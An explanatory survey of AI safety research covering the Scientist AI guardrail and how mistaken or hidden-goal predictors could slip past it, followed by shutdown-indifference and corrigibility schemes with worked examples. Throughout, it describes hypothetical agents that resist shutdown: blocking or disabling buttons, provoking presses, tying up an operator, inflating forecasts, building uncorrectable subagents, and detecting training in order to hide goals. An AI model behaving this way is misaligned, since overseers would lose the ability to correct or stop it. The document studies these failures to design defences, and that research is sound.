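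Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. They imagine a predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's messages. To cause severe harm to 100 users, it might have to approve 100 harmful messages for each of them. If each of these 10,000 errors had a 1% chance and they were all independent, the probability of making them all would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The figure is only meant to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

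A neural network's errors are often related. A predictor that has wrongly learned to treat flattery as harmless could approve all 10,000 messages because of that one mistake, and the probability would then be closer to 1%. Bengio and colleagues accept that dangerous predictors could be much more common if the harmful errors barely affect the training loss. The argument is therefore much stronger for harms that require many unrelated errors than for harms that a single error could cause.

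They argue that C should be small because nothing in the training objective favors dangerous predictors. Training could still favor them by accident if they share a feature that it does select for. Consequence-invariance rules out direct selection for dangerous predictors but not this accidental kind, so the theorem needs a separate assumption that limits C.

In practice, nobody can directly compute C or R. Bengio and colleagues propose searching many predictors with similar losses for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it. They also offer a simpler result for readers who doubt the assumption about C. With enough computation, the predictor approaches Pₙ, and the system becomes as safe as one that uses Pₙ. This result doesn't cover dangerous predictors that might arise earlier in training.

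Both results measure danger by Pₙ's own probabilities. If the dataset contains too little about some hazard, Pₙ may underestimate it, and a predictor that matches Pₙ perfectly will still count as safe.

### Comparing an answer with silence

The safety filter is called the *guardrail*. Before the scaffold publishes an answer, the predictor estimates the probability of H if the answer goes out and if the system abstains. The guardrail computes

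Δ = max(0, log-odds of H if published − log-odds of H if withheld)

and withholds the answer if Δ reaches a threshold, α. This is a counterfactual condition, since at most one of the two things will happen. Its baseline is inaction, as in several proposals for limiting an agent's impact.

If the risk of harm is 1% with silence and 2% with an answer, Δ is about 0.70, and a guardrail with α = 0.5 withholds the answer. If the risk is 50% with silence and 60% with an answer, Δ is about 0.41, and the same guardrail allows the answer. The allowed answer adds ten percentage points of risk and the withheld one adds one, so a high baseline risk can hide a large increase in harm. Because Δ measures risk relative to silence, a system that never answers adds no risk by definition, even if a hospital relies on it for emergency dosing advice and patients die without that advice. Bengio and colleagues restrict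 their analysis to settings where withholding is the cautious choice, and write that other settings need a separate analysis.

An error about the baseline can be just as serious. Suppose the true risk is 1% with silence and 5% with an answer, so Δ is about 1.65, well above the threshold. If the predictor correctly estimates the 5% but puts the risk with silence at 4%, Δ falls to 0.23 and the system gives the answer. A system that nearly always answers will have few cases of silence to learn from. Bengio and colleagues want to train the predictor on questions about the effects of its own answers, partly by using toy situations where a forecast changes the outcome. Operators could also withhold a random sample of low-stakes answers and observe what happens.

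If α is above 0, a constant predictor disables the guardrail, because it assigns the same risk to acting and not acting. Δ is then 0 and every action gets through. LawZero also wants the predictor to check other AI systems' actions. In one of Lu and Bengio's examples, an AI agent proposes a software patch and the predictor estimates whether it would fix the vulnerability, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. If the rule for approving patches used the same comparison with inaction, a constant predictor would let every patch through. An untrained network that answers close to 50% to every question would do nearly the same, so when the system being checked is harmful, dangerous predictors might be common in some loss bands. Adding an absolute limit on predicted harm would catch a predictor that always answers 50%, but not one that always answers 1%. Bengio and colleagues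 require that safety questions make up a minimum share of training, which penalizes both predictors.

Small risks can also add up. Suppose each of 100 answers raises the log-odds of H by 0.1, well below the threshold. Together they raise it by 10, enough to take a probability of 0.1% to about 96%. If each comparison starts from the situation earlier answers created, the guardrail never measures the total increase. Bengio and colleagues therefore assume separately that the whole sequence of answers stays within an acceptable limit. They suggest giving the system a risk budget that covers all its answers, but leave the details to future work.

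### Hidden goals and agents built on the predictor

Paul Christiano objected in 2016 that some explanations of the data might contain agents with their own goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* replies that adding an agent makes an explanation longer, and the prior favors short ones. Ten extra bits of description make an explanation 1,024 times less probable. The paper also argues that when computing power is limited, working out a takeover plan would use resources needed for accurate prediction. It still calls for more research on this threat.

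The predictor's weights could also contain a goal that never appears in its explanations. Bengio and colleagues try to expose such goals by having the system state the hypotheses behind its predictions in ordinary language and scoring it on whether those hypotheses are consistent with each other. They acknowledge that this only partly solves the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*, or getting a model to report what it internally represents, because a network may contain information that it can't express in words. If a hidden goal still led to harmful answers, their argument would again depend on such predictors being rare.

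Even a perfectly honest predictor can become part of an agent. A user could repeatedly ask what an agent would do next to reach some goal, carry out each answer and feed back the results. The combined system would then pursue the goal, even if each prediction were accurate. The 2026 safety argument doesn't cover agents built this way, deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, manipulated questions or interactions between several predictors. Lu and Bengio therefore treat the predictor as one layer of protection among several, along with limits on what an agent can access, independent checks, monitoring and human approval.

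Bengio told Fortune (2026) that he was "very confident" that people can build AI systems without hidden goals. The theorem supports a more conditional claim, and the paper reports no experiments. The paper specifies what the software that converts documents into statements must achieve, but gives no algorithm for it. Bengio and colleagues want to train the predictor from scratch, though they think adapting an existing language model could provide early evidence. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described the system as still being built.

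In 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues at LawZero reported that language models can recognize two kinds of interference with their internal activity: *dropout*, which randomly switches off parts of a network, and random noise. Developers have used dropout in training and sometimes add noise when a model is in use, so a model might be able to tell whether it is being trained or used. The study looked at existing language models, but a predictor with a hidden goal could use such a signal to give honest answers only during training, which might let the goal survive.

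## Agents made indifferent to being shut down

Scientist AI only makes predictions, but an agent that pursues a goal has a reason to resist shutdown, because it achieves nothing more once it is off. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a person with a finger on a detonator who will blow up an AI at the first sign that it is turning on people. This offers little protection, since a very capable AI would first take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposes leaving the AI's goal as it is but compensating the AI, on its own scale of value, for whatever it would lose in the explosion. The AI would then gain nothing by disarming the explosives. If it did turn on people, it would probably leave the explosives armed, because a plan with fewer steps is less likely to fail.

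### Compensating an agent for its shutdown

A *utility function*, u, gives a number to each complete course of events, with higher numbers for those the AI prefers. In Armstrong's design, a random event X decides whether the explosives go off. Among all courses of events that share the same past up to X, let U₁ be the average utility of those in which X happens, and U₀ the average of those in which it doesn't. Armstrong replaces u with v:

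v = u, if X doesn't happen

v = u − U₁ + U₀, if X happens

When X happens, the average of v is U₁ − U₁ + U₀ = U₀, the same as when it doesn't, so the AI gains nothing by making X more or less likely. The designer doesn't need to understand u, since the correction uses only averages the AI can compute. Armstrong preferred X to be something like a quantum measurement, because if the AI could tell beforehand that one outcome was impossible, computing that outcome's average would mean dividing zero by zero, as with the predictor asked about a deletion that never happened.

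Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, applied the idea to a shutdown button. Their agent takes a first action, a₁. People then press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts once more. U_N is the agent's normal utility function, and U_S is one that rewards it for shutting down properly. The combined utility is

U = U_N, if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a₁), if somebody presses it

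f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press, a₁] − E[U_S | press, a₁]

The first part of f gives the agent the value it could expect from carrying on. The second part subtracts the value it could expect from shutting down, so that the agent doesn't gain from a shutdown either.

Suppose an agent expects a utility of 100 from carrying on, and U_S is 10 if it shuts down and 0 if it ignores the button. If the agent just does its work, there is a 50% chance that people press the button. It can also block the button, which cuts the chance to 1%, or provoke people into pressing it, which raises the chance to 99%. Either of these actions lowers its utility by 1. The table gives the average utility of each first action.

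| First action | Shutdown worth 10 | Shutdown worth 150 | Shutdown compensated by f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the work | 55 | 125 | 100 |
| Block the button | 98.1 | 99.5 | 99 |
| Provoke a press | 10.9 | 149.5 | 99 |

If a shutdown is worth only 10, the agent blocks the button, and if it is worth 150, the agent gets people to press it. Soares and colleagues prove that, in general, the first failure occurs whenever the shutdown reward is too low and the second whenever it is too high. They consider the second potentially very dangerous, because an agent that can't reach its own button might deliberately do harm to make people press it.

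With compensation, f is 90 if the agent does its work, so it gets 10 + 90 = 100 from a shutdown. If the agent blocks the button, f is 89 and it gets 99 whatever happens, so blocking only lowers its payoff by 1. Once somebody has pressed the button, f is fixed. The agent then shuts down because it gets 100 for doing so and 90 for ignoring the button.

A fixed shutdown reward of 100 would also work in this example, but only until the agent's prospects changed. If the agent won a lottery and could then expect 1,000 from carrying on, it would again have an incentive to block the button. The correction f avoids this problem because it changes with the agent's prospects.

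### The 2015 requirements

Soares and colleagues call an agent *corrigible* if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to correct it or turn it off. Such an agent doesn't deceive or manipulate its programmers. It repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and it stays correctable as it modifies itself or builds new systems. Soares and colleagues also list five requirements for an agent with a shutdown button. Researchers still use these requirements; Nayebi (2026), for example, starts from a version of the list.

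| Requirement | Does compensation meet it? |
|---|---|
| 1. The agent shuts down when people press the button | Yes |
| 2. It has no incentive to prevent a press | Only partly: it won't pay just to make a press less likely, but it gains by preventing presses that would follow good news |
| 3. It has no incentive to cause a press | Only partly: it gains by arranging for a press to follow bad news |
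| 4. It builds subagents and successors only if they also obey shutdown commands | No |
| 5. Otherwise it pursues its normal goal | Yes, but in the way an agent would if it were certain that nobody will press the button |

The fourth requirement fails because the agent gains nothing by making a shutdown go well. In the paper's example, an agent starting a construction project writes the software that controls the heavy machinery. Suppose that making the machines stop when people press the button lowers the agent's utility by 0.1, and that U_S is 10 if they stop after a press and −1,000 if they keep running. If the agent makes them stoppable, it gets 99.9 without a press and 10 + 89.9 = 99.9 with one, where f supplies the 89.9. If it doesn't, it gets 100 without a press and −1,000 + 1,100 = 100 with one, because f grows to 1,100. The agent therefore builds machines that ignore the button,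 to gain 0.1. A harsher penalty wouldn't help, because f would grow by the same amount.

The subtraction in f causes this. A later article with the same title as Armstrong's paper, *Utility indifference*, draws the general lesson to "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function."

The agent treats its own button the same way. In the table above, the agent rejected blocking the button only because doing so had a downside. If stacking crates against the control-room door made the work slightly easier, the agent would do it. The shutdown condition would then have no effect, because nobody could reach the button.

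Soares and colleagues see a conflict between the fourth and fifth requirements. An agent that acts exactly like one with the normal goal until somebody presses the button will take every small gain, regardless of how that affects later shutdowns. If the fourth requirement takes priority, somebody has to specify how much the agent should give up to meet it. Setting no limit would be a bad answer, since the agent could use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down.

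### Bad news and inflated forecasts

The second and third requirements fail in a less obvious way. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so its expected utility is 5. The agent then builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. Nobody else presses the button, so it goes unpressed only when the coin lands heads, and E[U_N | no press] is 10. When the coin lands tails, the arm presses the button and the agent receives 10 in compensation. Building the arm therefore raises the agent's expected utility from 5 to 10, although the coin lands tails as often as before.

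An agent like this would also take bad gambles. Suppose it can choose between a certain 100 and a 1% chance of 1,000, which is worth 10 on average. If it can arrange for its shutdown button to be pressed whenever it loses, it values the gamble at 1,000 and takes it, and 99 times out of 100 it is shut down. If it can't reach the button, it might commit itself to doing something destructive after every loss so that people press it. Conversely, if it learns that people would shut it down after an event it regards as very good news, it has an incentive to change those people.

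The error is conditioning on "nobody presses the button," which here implies that the coin landed heads, instead of intervening to keep the button unpressed. Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning might fix this. If the agent were compensated after tails with what it would have received had the arm failed, the compensation would be 0, and the arm would be useless.

Even then, the compensation depends on a forecast. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes that the agent knows and uses the true model of its world. Without that assumption, an agent that can influence the forecast can raise its own compensation. Suppose carrying on is really worth 100, but the agent has fed its forecasting system misleading data that raises the forecast to 200. The agent would then receive twice as much for being shut down as for carrying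 on, so it would have a reason both to inflate the forecast and to get itself shut down.

The agent also has no reason to keep the compensation scheme itself, because, as Armstrong and O'Rourke point out, deleting it would not change the agent's expected reward. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full expected shutdown score. Subtracting only 99% of it would leave the agent a 1% share, which would be enough to change the decision about the construction machines. With a 50% chance of a press, the agent now loses 5 on average if it builds machines that ignore the button, compared with 0.1 if it makes them stoppable. But the agent is then no longer quite indifferent. With stoppable machines it gets 100 if people press the button and 99.9 if they don't, so it would give up a little reward to be shut down. Any share of the shutdown score that makes the agent care about shutting down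 well also gives it a preference about whether it is shut down.

### Planning as if the button never works

Until somebody presses the button, a compensated agent behaves exactly as if it believed nobody ever will. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this *effective disbelief*. The agent may know an event's true probability, but it acts as if that probability were zero.

A designer can produce effective disbelief in an event Z without any compensation, provided the agent can't influence Z. The designer gives the agent a constant reward, c, whenever Z happens, and its usual reward, R, otherwise. The average reward is

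P(Z) · c + (1 − P(Z)) · E[R | not Z]

Only the last factor depends on what the agent does, so it plans entirely for the case where Z doesn't happen. If Z is "the coin lands heads," the agent will accept a bet that pays 1 on tails and costs 1,000 on heads.

Armstrong and O'Rourke give an example in which indifference can be useful. A robot hands out wristbands to adults at a concert and later earns a reward of 1 for each drink it sells to somebody with a wristband. Humans check only 1% of the guests, and the robot loses 1 for each mistake they find. Its best policy is to give everybody a wristband, which earns 0.99 per guest, while judging guests by how old they look earns only about 0.50. If the robot's reward is instead zero whenever a guest goes unchecked, it plans as if humans check everybody and gives wristbands only to guests it believes are adults.

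To apply this to shutdown, a designer could connect the shutdown button through a random device that fails once in a million times, and give the agent a constant reward whenever the device works. The agent would then plan only for the case where the device fails. It wouldn't resist a press, because in that case the button does nothing. For the same reason, it would take no precautions for the case where the button works. It might leave a crane's load hanging over a road, or start a chemical process that only it can safely end, because it plans as if it will always be there to finish.

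*Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), by Laurent Orseau and Armstrong, applies a related idea to agents that learn by trial and error. Its example is a warehouse robot that gets more reward for fetching boxes from outside than for sorting them indoors. When it rains, a person switches the robot off and carries it inside. The robot may learn from this that going outside brings little reward, and stop doing it. In the paper's terms, an agent is *safely interruptible* if interruptions don't stop it from learning the policy that would be best without them.

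Q-learning, a standard method, has this property under certain conditions. After each step, it updates its estimates as if the agent were going to take the best available action next, even if a person forces it to do something else. A similar method called Sarsa learns from the action that actually follows, so it must be modified to have the property. The interruption changes the agent's actions but not its reward, so there is no compensation to calculate. But a robot that has learned to ignore interruptions also has no reason to repair a broken off switch.

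### Assuming that the signal will come anyway

Some designs instead have the AI assume that a shutdown signal will arrive whatever it does. One example is a small program described in an online discussion titled *Corrigibility*, like the 2015 paper. The AI in this program can copy itself, and it loses heavily if it would fail to respond to the signal. One available action, "turn evil," earns more at first than ordinary work. The AI simulates what would follow, finds that it would no longer obey the signal, and rejects the action. A commenter objected that the programmers had in effect told the AI what to avoid. A better test would be whether it also rejected a way of manipulating people that nobody had anticipated.

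A second program tested this, and the AI failed. The program's world consists of a yard, a lounge, a forbidden room and a control room. The AI earns 3 points each time it works in the forbidden room and 1 point each time it works elsewhere, and it loses 1,000 points if it doesn't react to the shutdown signal. If it enters the forbidden room, a human operator walks from the lounge to the control room to send the signal. The AI goes to the lounge first, ties the operator's shoelaces together so the operator can't move, and then works in the forbidden room for the rest of the run.

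The AI's assumption covers whether the signal comes, but not when it comes. Each step of delay in the forbidden room earns the AI another 3 points, and the penalty never applies because the AI would obey the signal if it arrived. The agent that locked the control room met its safety condition in the same way.

### The lobbying car factory

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) tested compensation in a simulated car factory. In each step the agent can build 10 petrol cars or 10 electric ones. Petrol cars earn 2 each until people press a button to end their production, and −2 each after that. Electric cars always earn 1 each. If the agent doesn't interfere, people press the button at the end of step 6. The agent can instead build 9 petrol cars in a step and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press.

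Without compensation, the agent lobbied to delay the press at every nonzero level of lobbying power Holtman tried. Adjusting the rewards by hand stopped the lobbying only when electric cars earned exactly 2 after the press. At 1.5 the agent lobbied for a later press, and at 2.5 for an earlier one. Holtman then had the agent calculate the compensation at the moment of the press, as the value of carrying on minus the value of switching over. This stopped the lobbying at all five levels tested.

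This version calculates the compensation from the actual state of the world when people press the button. If a coin has already landed tails, the compensation reflects that, so the agent gains nothing by building an arm to press the button.

In other runs, effective disbelief led the agent to build fewer cars than it could have, even though it predicted the future perfectly and so knew exactly when people would press the button. The agent spent all of step 6 installing an upgrade that would double petrol production, but people pressed the button at the end of that step, so it never used the upgrade. It turned down another upgrade that would have doubled its output of electric cars for the rest of the run. In a third setup, something was going to disable electric production at step 10, and the agent could prevent this at step 3 by building one car fewer. It didn't, and it produced nothing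 after step 10.

Holtman therefore added a sixth requirement, that the agent must maintain whatever it needs for a minimally successful shutdown. To enforce this, Holtman included in the normal reward a penalty of 10,000 for any step from which an agent in shutdown mode couldn't earn at least 5. Because the penalty applies before anybody presses the button, the compensation doesn't cancel it. With the penalty, the agent gave up the one car and kept electric production working.

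The agent had no such reason to protect the button. Holtman let it press or permanently disable the button during step 3, and varied how doing so affected car production in that step. The agent left the button alone if production fell by 1%, was indifferent if production stayed the same, and pressed or disabled the button if production rose by 1%. Holtman's solution is to make tampering take a lot of resources. For example, a remote center could keep sending the agent signed messages that permit it to continue, and the agent would treat their absence as a button press. To disable this button, the agent would have to break the encryption or steal the key.

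Subagents are harder to deal with. Given the chance to build a second assembly line, the compensated agent was indifferent to whether that line would obey a stop signal. Adding the penalty made it choose a line that would obey. Reducing the compensation to 90% did too, but the agent then lobbied a little. Neither change would work for a line that makes only petrol engines, because the shutdown reward counts complete cars, so making engines doesn't lower it.

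### What Holtman proved

Holtman proved that before a press the agent with both corrections acts exactly like an agent with the normal reward, including the penalty, and that after a press it acts exactly like one with the shutdown reward. The proof makes three assumptions:

- The agent can always find a best action that leaves its reward function intact, and it chooses that action.
- The rewards don't depend on which reward function the agent is running.
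- Nothing else in the world reacts to which one it is running.

The first assumption fails if somebody offers the agent a large enough bribe. In one simulation, a visitor offered the agent free petrol cars for deleting its compensation scheme. It refused 4 cars but accepted 6, then went back to lobbying. Adding a penalty of 10,000 for changing its reward function raised the bribe needed to about 5,000 cars. But a large penalty might also make an agent devote a lot of resources to guarding against meteorites, or give in to anybody who threatened to alter it.

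Holtman states that the design meets all five of the 2015 requirements and the sixth. For subagents, this depends on Holtman's assumption that capable agents will usually want to keep control of what they build, since they may need to give it new tasks later. That seems likely for a factory whose plans keep changing, but much less certain for a system that the agent builds once for a single purpose, like the construction machines.

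In an online exchange, Alex Turner objected to Holtman's description of such an agent as "corrigible," since the proof shows only that it satisfies a formal property that might correspond to corrigible behavior in some situations. He doubted that designers could reliably identify the button in the world model of a very capable AI, and asked how the AI would distinguish people pressing the button from a rock falling on it. Holtman agreed that the result covers only the listed properties, and said it is standard practice for a mathematical paper to define a word formally. The design deliberately counts any press, because Holtman doesn't trust a machine-learning system to tell people from rocks in an emergency, and an accidental stop is only inconvenient. This answers the question about the rock, but Turner's broader point still matters for anyone who relies on the proof, because an agent can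 have every proven property and still disable its button for a 1% gain.

### Planning in an edited world

Compensation terms are hard to interpret, so Holtman later turned to counterfactual planning, which builds the disbelief directly into the invented world the agent plans in, called the *planning world*. For the stop button, the planning world is the agent's learned model of the real world, changed only so that pressing the button has no effect on the agent. In the real world, a separate rule makes the agent do nothing once somebody has pressed the button.

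Holtman adds two more automatic stops to the same rule. One is a time limit. The other stops the agent if its total expected reward rises above a set level, which could mean the agent has suddenly become much more powerful.

Holtman argues that the agent's reward function applies only in the planning world, where the button isn't an obstacle to reward. In Holtman's view, the common objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent would see the button as an obstacle and remove it confuses the two worlds.

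Suppose an agent with a terminal for revising its reward function can either make 10 paperclips, for a reward of 10, or type in a new reward function that gives a reward of 10 to the power 10,000 in the next step. If it plans with an accurate model of the world, it types in the new function, and it would fight for the terminal even with a 1% chance of winning. If the model is edited so that the current reward function scores every future step, whatever anybody types later, the agent gains nothing by typing and makes paperclips. Holtman notes that an earlier agent built with compensation terms behaves in exactly the same way.

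The edit removes only the direct incentive. The agent might still block access to the button if it plans to threaten people into making paperclips and predicts that blocking access first will make the threats work better. It might also take the terminal apart for scrap metal, since it is indifferent only to the signal. Holtman suggests putting the terminal far from the factory and giving the agent a cheaper supply of metal nearby. In one simulation, the modeled people physically attacked the agent because their terminal didn't work. Planning for such attacks can distort what the agent does in the real world, where the terminal does work.

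### When people's wishes depend on the agent

None of these designs gives the agent a positive reason to keep its shutdown button within people's reach. *Stop button* proposes adding two scores to create such a reason. The first measures how well the agent shuts down in a modeled world where somebody tries to press the button, and the second how well it does its normal job in a modeled world where nobody tries. In both, the designer sets people's wishes directly, so the agent gains nothing by manipulating them. Locking the door to the button would lower the first score, so the agent has a reason to leave it open.

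The proposal has acknowledged flaws: the agent might constantly watch people for signs that they want it stopped, and it would have no reason to make the systems it builds obey the button. *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* aims to make those systems, and any that they build, obey the button too. But one part of its agent assumes that people will press the button even if somebody has removed it, so that part does not count the button's removal as a loss.

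A commenter on *Stop button* raised a more basic problem. In the modeled worlds used for training, people's wish to stop the agent never depends on what the agent does, but in real life it would. The commenter imagines the agent setting up equipment to kill everybody. People see this and rush to the button, but the agent locks the doors because it has learned to respond only to wishes that somebody set from outside.

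The author replied that training would include cases where people's wishes change partway through a run, sometimes after the agent has given them good reason. An agent that locked the doors in those cases would get a low score, so it should learn to leave them open. The commenter still expected a capable agent to notice that people in the real world react to its behavior in ways they never did in training. Good behavior in training would then be weak evidence of how the agent will act. The author later admitted underestimating this problem, but expected it to matter less for a stop button, since an agent that works as intended shuts down soon after people first try to stop it.

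## Rewarding an agent as if it had refused correction

An agent that can't refuse a shutdown order has a reason to stop people from giving one. Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, therefore lets the agent refuse without penalty but removes its reason to. The reward for each action is the value the agent would expect if it took that action and refused shutdown, plus a small bonus if it actually accepts. *Defining corrigible and useful goals*, Hudson's longer online explanation, compares this to replacing a "Shutdown" button with a "Please Shut Down" button.

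Hudson treats shutdown as a kind of *update*, a change to the agent's goal. People send updates through *designated channels*, such as a stop button or a code phrase.

### How the reward changes

The transformed reward is

R_C(s, aᵢ, s′) = Q(s, a₀) + δ · 1[i = 1]

- s is the state in which the agent chooses, and s′ is the state that follows. Since s′ doesn't appear on the right-hand side, the reward doesn't depend on what actually happens next.
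- a is an ordinary action, such as building a car. The subscript i is the agent's answer to any update that arrives during the action: 0 means refuse and 1 means accept.
- Q(s, a₀) is the total discounted reward that the agent predicts under its original goal if it takes action a, refuses any update and keeps pursuing that goal.
- 1[i = 1] equals 1 if the agent accepts and 0 if it refuses, and δ is the size of the bonus.

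The transformed goal has a discount factor of 0, so the agent considers only the reward for its current action. It can still plan ahead, because Q already includes the rewards of later steps.

Suppose an agent is doing a job that will be worth U* = 10 when it finishes, and a shutdown request will arrive before then. The agent can unplug the cable that carries the request, but doing so reduces its payoff by c = 1. If it cannot refuse the request, working is worth 0 and unplugging is worth 9, so it unplugs. The table shows what happens when it can refuse, with δ = 0.1.

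| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Work and accept | 0 | 10.1 |
| Work and refuse | 10 | 10 |
| Unplug and accept | 9 | 9.1 |
| Unplug and refuse | 9 | 9 |

The agent now leaves the cable alone under both goals, but it refuses the request under the original goal and accepts it under the transformed one. When it accepts, it shuts down with the job unfinished, even though it received 10.1 for choosing to work. It also has no reason to provoke a request, because it gets the bonus for being willing to accept one, whether or not one arrives.

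### What the theorem proves

Hudson calls a goal *corrigible* if the agent's best actions would stay the same in a world where updates sent through the designated channels didn't change its goal. This must hold no matter in which situations updates lose their effect. The agent that can't refuse fails this test because it unplugs the cable, but would do its work instead if updates had no effect.

The definition doesn't require the agent to accept any update. An agent with a discount factor of 0 that earns 1 for each refusal and nothing else would refuse every update. It would do the same if updates had no effect, so its goal counts as corrigible. In Hudson's design, the agent accepts updates because of the bonus δ.

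The main theorem covers every *basic* goal, meaning one that places no value on which goal the agent has. Hudson proves that the transformed version of such a goal is corrigible. Hudson also proves that the transformed agent serves the original goal as well as an agent that pursues it directly, until the first update request arrives. Both agents choose the same ordinary actions until then.

This second part assumes that an action has the same results whatever the agent's goal, apart from some chance that the goal persists. Holtman's proof needed a similar assumption. The assumption would fail if, for example, customers avoided an agent because they knew its owner could stop it halfway through a job.

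### Two gridworld experiments

Hudson tested the transformation in small simulated worlds made of tiles. In the first, an agent has to cross two tiles to reach a goal, and each tile has a 90% chance of shutting the agent down. Only one tile sends its shutdown signal through a designated channel. Each tile has a button that disables it. The agent should disable the tile that doesn't use this channel, cross the other without disabling it, and accept a shutdown if the signal comes.

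Hudson compared the transformed agent, which had δ = 8, with a standard agent, two agents that earned extra for shutting down on request (2 for one and 128 for the other), and one that couldn't refuse. All the agents earned 32 for reaching the goal. The table shows the results of 64 training runs of each agent when both tiles were active at the start.

| Agent | Accepted shutdown | Refused shutdown | Disabled the designated tile | Reached the goal |
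|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformed | 89% | 0% | 3% | 11% |
| Standard | 6% | 78% | 11% | 88% |
| Extra 2 for shutdown | 6% | 78% | 11% | 86% |
| Extra 128 for shutdown | 9% | 75% | 11% | 86% |
| Can't refuse | 0% | 0% | 63% | 48% |

Because the signal comes only 90% of the time, the transformed agent accepted almost every shutdown it could. When the designated tile was off from the start, the agent reached the goal in all 64 runs.

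The agent that earned 128 for shutting down should have accepted shutdown too, since the goal was worth only 32. It refused in three-quarters of the runs, so it evidently hadn't learned its best policy. Hudson had trained all the agents on example routes in which they refused every shutdown before they began learning by trial and error. The experiment therefore shows that agents can learn the transformed goal quickly, but it is a weaker test of how the other rewards would eventually lead agents to behave.

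In the second experiment, an agent received a reward of 1 for each fruit it picked, ripe or unripe. If it picked an unripe fruit under supervision, it had a 90% chance of receiving an update that would make it pick only ripe fruit. The agent should pick fruit the same way whether or not it is supervised, and accept the update when it comes.

The transformed agent accepted an update in 95% to 98% of runs, depending on how much fruit there was, while the standard agent refused in about 95% of runs. An agent that couldn't refuse learned to avoid supervised fruit. Where fruit was plentiful, it picked an average of 0.33 supervised fruits per run, compared with 1.09 for the transformed agent, and worked much longer before an update reached it. A reward of 64 for accepting did almost as well as the transformation where fruit was plentiful, with updates accepted in 96% of runs, but only 74% where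 it was scarce.

Hudson also tried the idea on language models by describing the transformed goal in their instructions. The models almost completely stopped trying to hide their reasoning from a monitor, and rarely switched the monitor off. This shows that models can follow such an instruction, but Hudson didn't train them on the transformed reward.

### When blocking an update costs nothing

The agent in the example leaves the cable alone only because unplugging it carries a penalty of 1. Without the penalty, working and unplugging are both worth 10.1, and the agent may do either. If unplugging the cable also frees a socket that makes the job worth 0.5 more, unplugging is worth 10.6, so the agent unplugs it. A larger bonus wouldn't help, because it raises both figures equally. The goal still counts as corrigible, since the agent would unplug the cable to free the socket even if updates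 had no effect. The agent in Holtman's car factory had the same weakness, and disabled its button for a 1% gain in production.

Hudson acknowledges the problem in a footnote and advises designers to ensure that every way of disrupting updates leaves the agent at least slightly worse off. *Defining corrigible and useful goals* also proposes many separate channels, including one that triggers an update whenever somebody disrupts another channel. An agent that wanted the socket would still pull out the cable, but this would trigger a shutdown, which it would accept. This works only if the designers anticipated that way of disrupting the channel, and an agent might find one they had missed.

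The agent also keeps its reasons to resist updates that arrive outside the designated channels. This is partly deliberate, because an agent that accepted changes from anybody would be easy to hijack. But if its overseers lost access to those channels and tried to cut the power, the agent could have a reason to stop them. Hudson thinks this problem would be smaller if the agent expected people to try the designated channels first. He also points out that people could use those channels to interrupt an attempt to seize power.

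### When refusals fail or never happen

Refusals must also succeed reliably. Suppose a refusal succeeds only 80% of the time, because people sometimes shut the agent down anyway. Working and refusing is then worth 8 under the original goal, and unplugging is still worth 9. After the transformation, the agent gets 8.1 for working and accepting and 9.1 for unplugging and accepting, so it unplugs.

Hudson suggests basing the reward on what would happen if the refusal succeeded, which brings the reward for working and accepting back up to 10.1. This is reasonable to predict if refusals nearly always succeed. If a shutdown button almost always worked, predicting what would happen if the agent survived a press would depend on the rare cases where the button failed, which Hudson says "can get very weird," with gods, aliens or simulations. Predictions about Scientist AI's deleted answers had a similar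 problem. Hudson avoids it by giving the agent a real ability to refuse.

Once trained, however, the agent always accepts correction, so it stops learning what follows a refusal. When no request arrives, accepting and refusing lead to the same result, and the agent can use this experience to improve its estimate of Q(s, a₀). But it can't learn from this experience how people react when it ignores a request.

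Hudson proposes carrying out some refusals at random, even when the agent has chosen to accept. Like the erasures of a counterfactual oracle, these refusals tie the estimate to real events. However, a real shutdown request will sometimes fail. If each request independently has a 1% chance of failing this way, the chance that three in a row all fail is one in a million. Hudson conjectures that the frequency of these random refusals could fall toward zero over time.

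A poor estimate wouldn't by itself make the agent refuse, because the same estimate determines the reward for accepting and for refusing. But it could make the agent block updates. If the agent wrongly estimated the value of working and refusing as 8 instead of 10, it would still prefer accepting to refusing, but would prefer unplugging to both.

### Rewards paid before the action

Compensation for shutdown gave an agent a reason to inflate its own forecasts. Hudson's agent gains nothing from inflated forecasts, because it receives its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, and it doesn't count later rewards. Suppose one available action is to feed misleading data to its forecasting system, so that every later estimate doubles. The reward for that action depends on the agent's present estimate of what the action would achieve under the original goal, so the doubling comes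 too late to increase it. Hudson proves a similar result for agents that could rewrite their own goals to make high rewards easier to get.

This assumes that the agent judges each action only by what that action causes, as in *causal decision theory*. An agent that treated its present choice as evidence about its later choices might give up some reward now because it expected its later self to follow the same policy. A commenter on *Defining corrigible and useful goals* objected that language models could follow other decision theories, and that training adjusts a whole policy instead of individual decisions. Hudson thinks training will favor causal decision theory by default. If it doesn't, Hudson suggests explicitly training models to use it, but worries that this wouldn't be robust.

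The commenter also pointed out that a system must first learn Q in a setting where it can refuse updates, which may be feasible only in a simulation. Hudson would shorten this stage by starting with a model that already understands the world well, and thinks the remaining danger is common to any training of very capable AI.

### Agents that create other agents

A corrigible agent might still build a helper that nobody can correct. Suppose the agent expects a value of 12 from such a helper. A correctable helper costs 0.5 more to train, so it would be worth 11.5 if nobody updated it, but the agent expects only 9 from it after allowing for possible updates.

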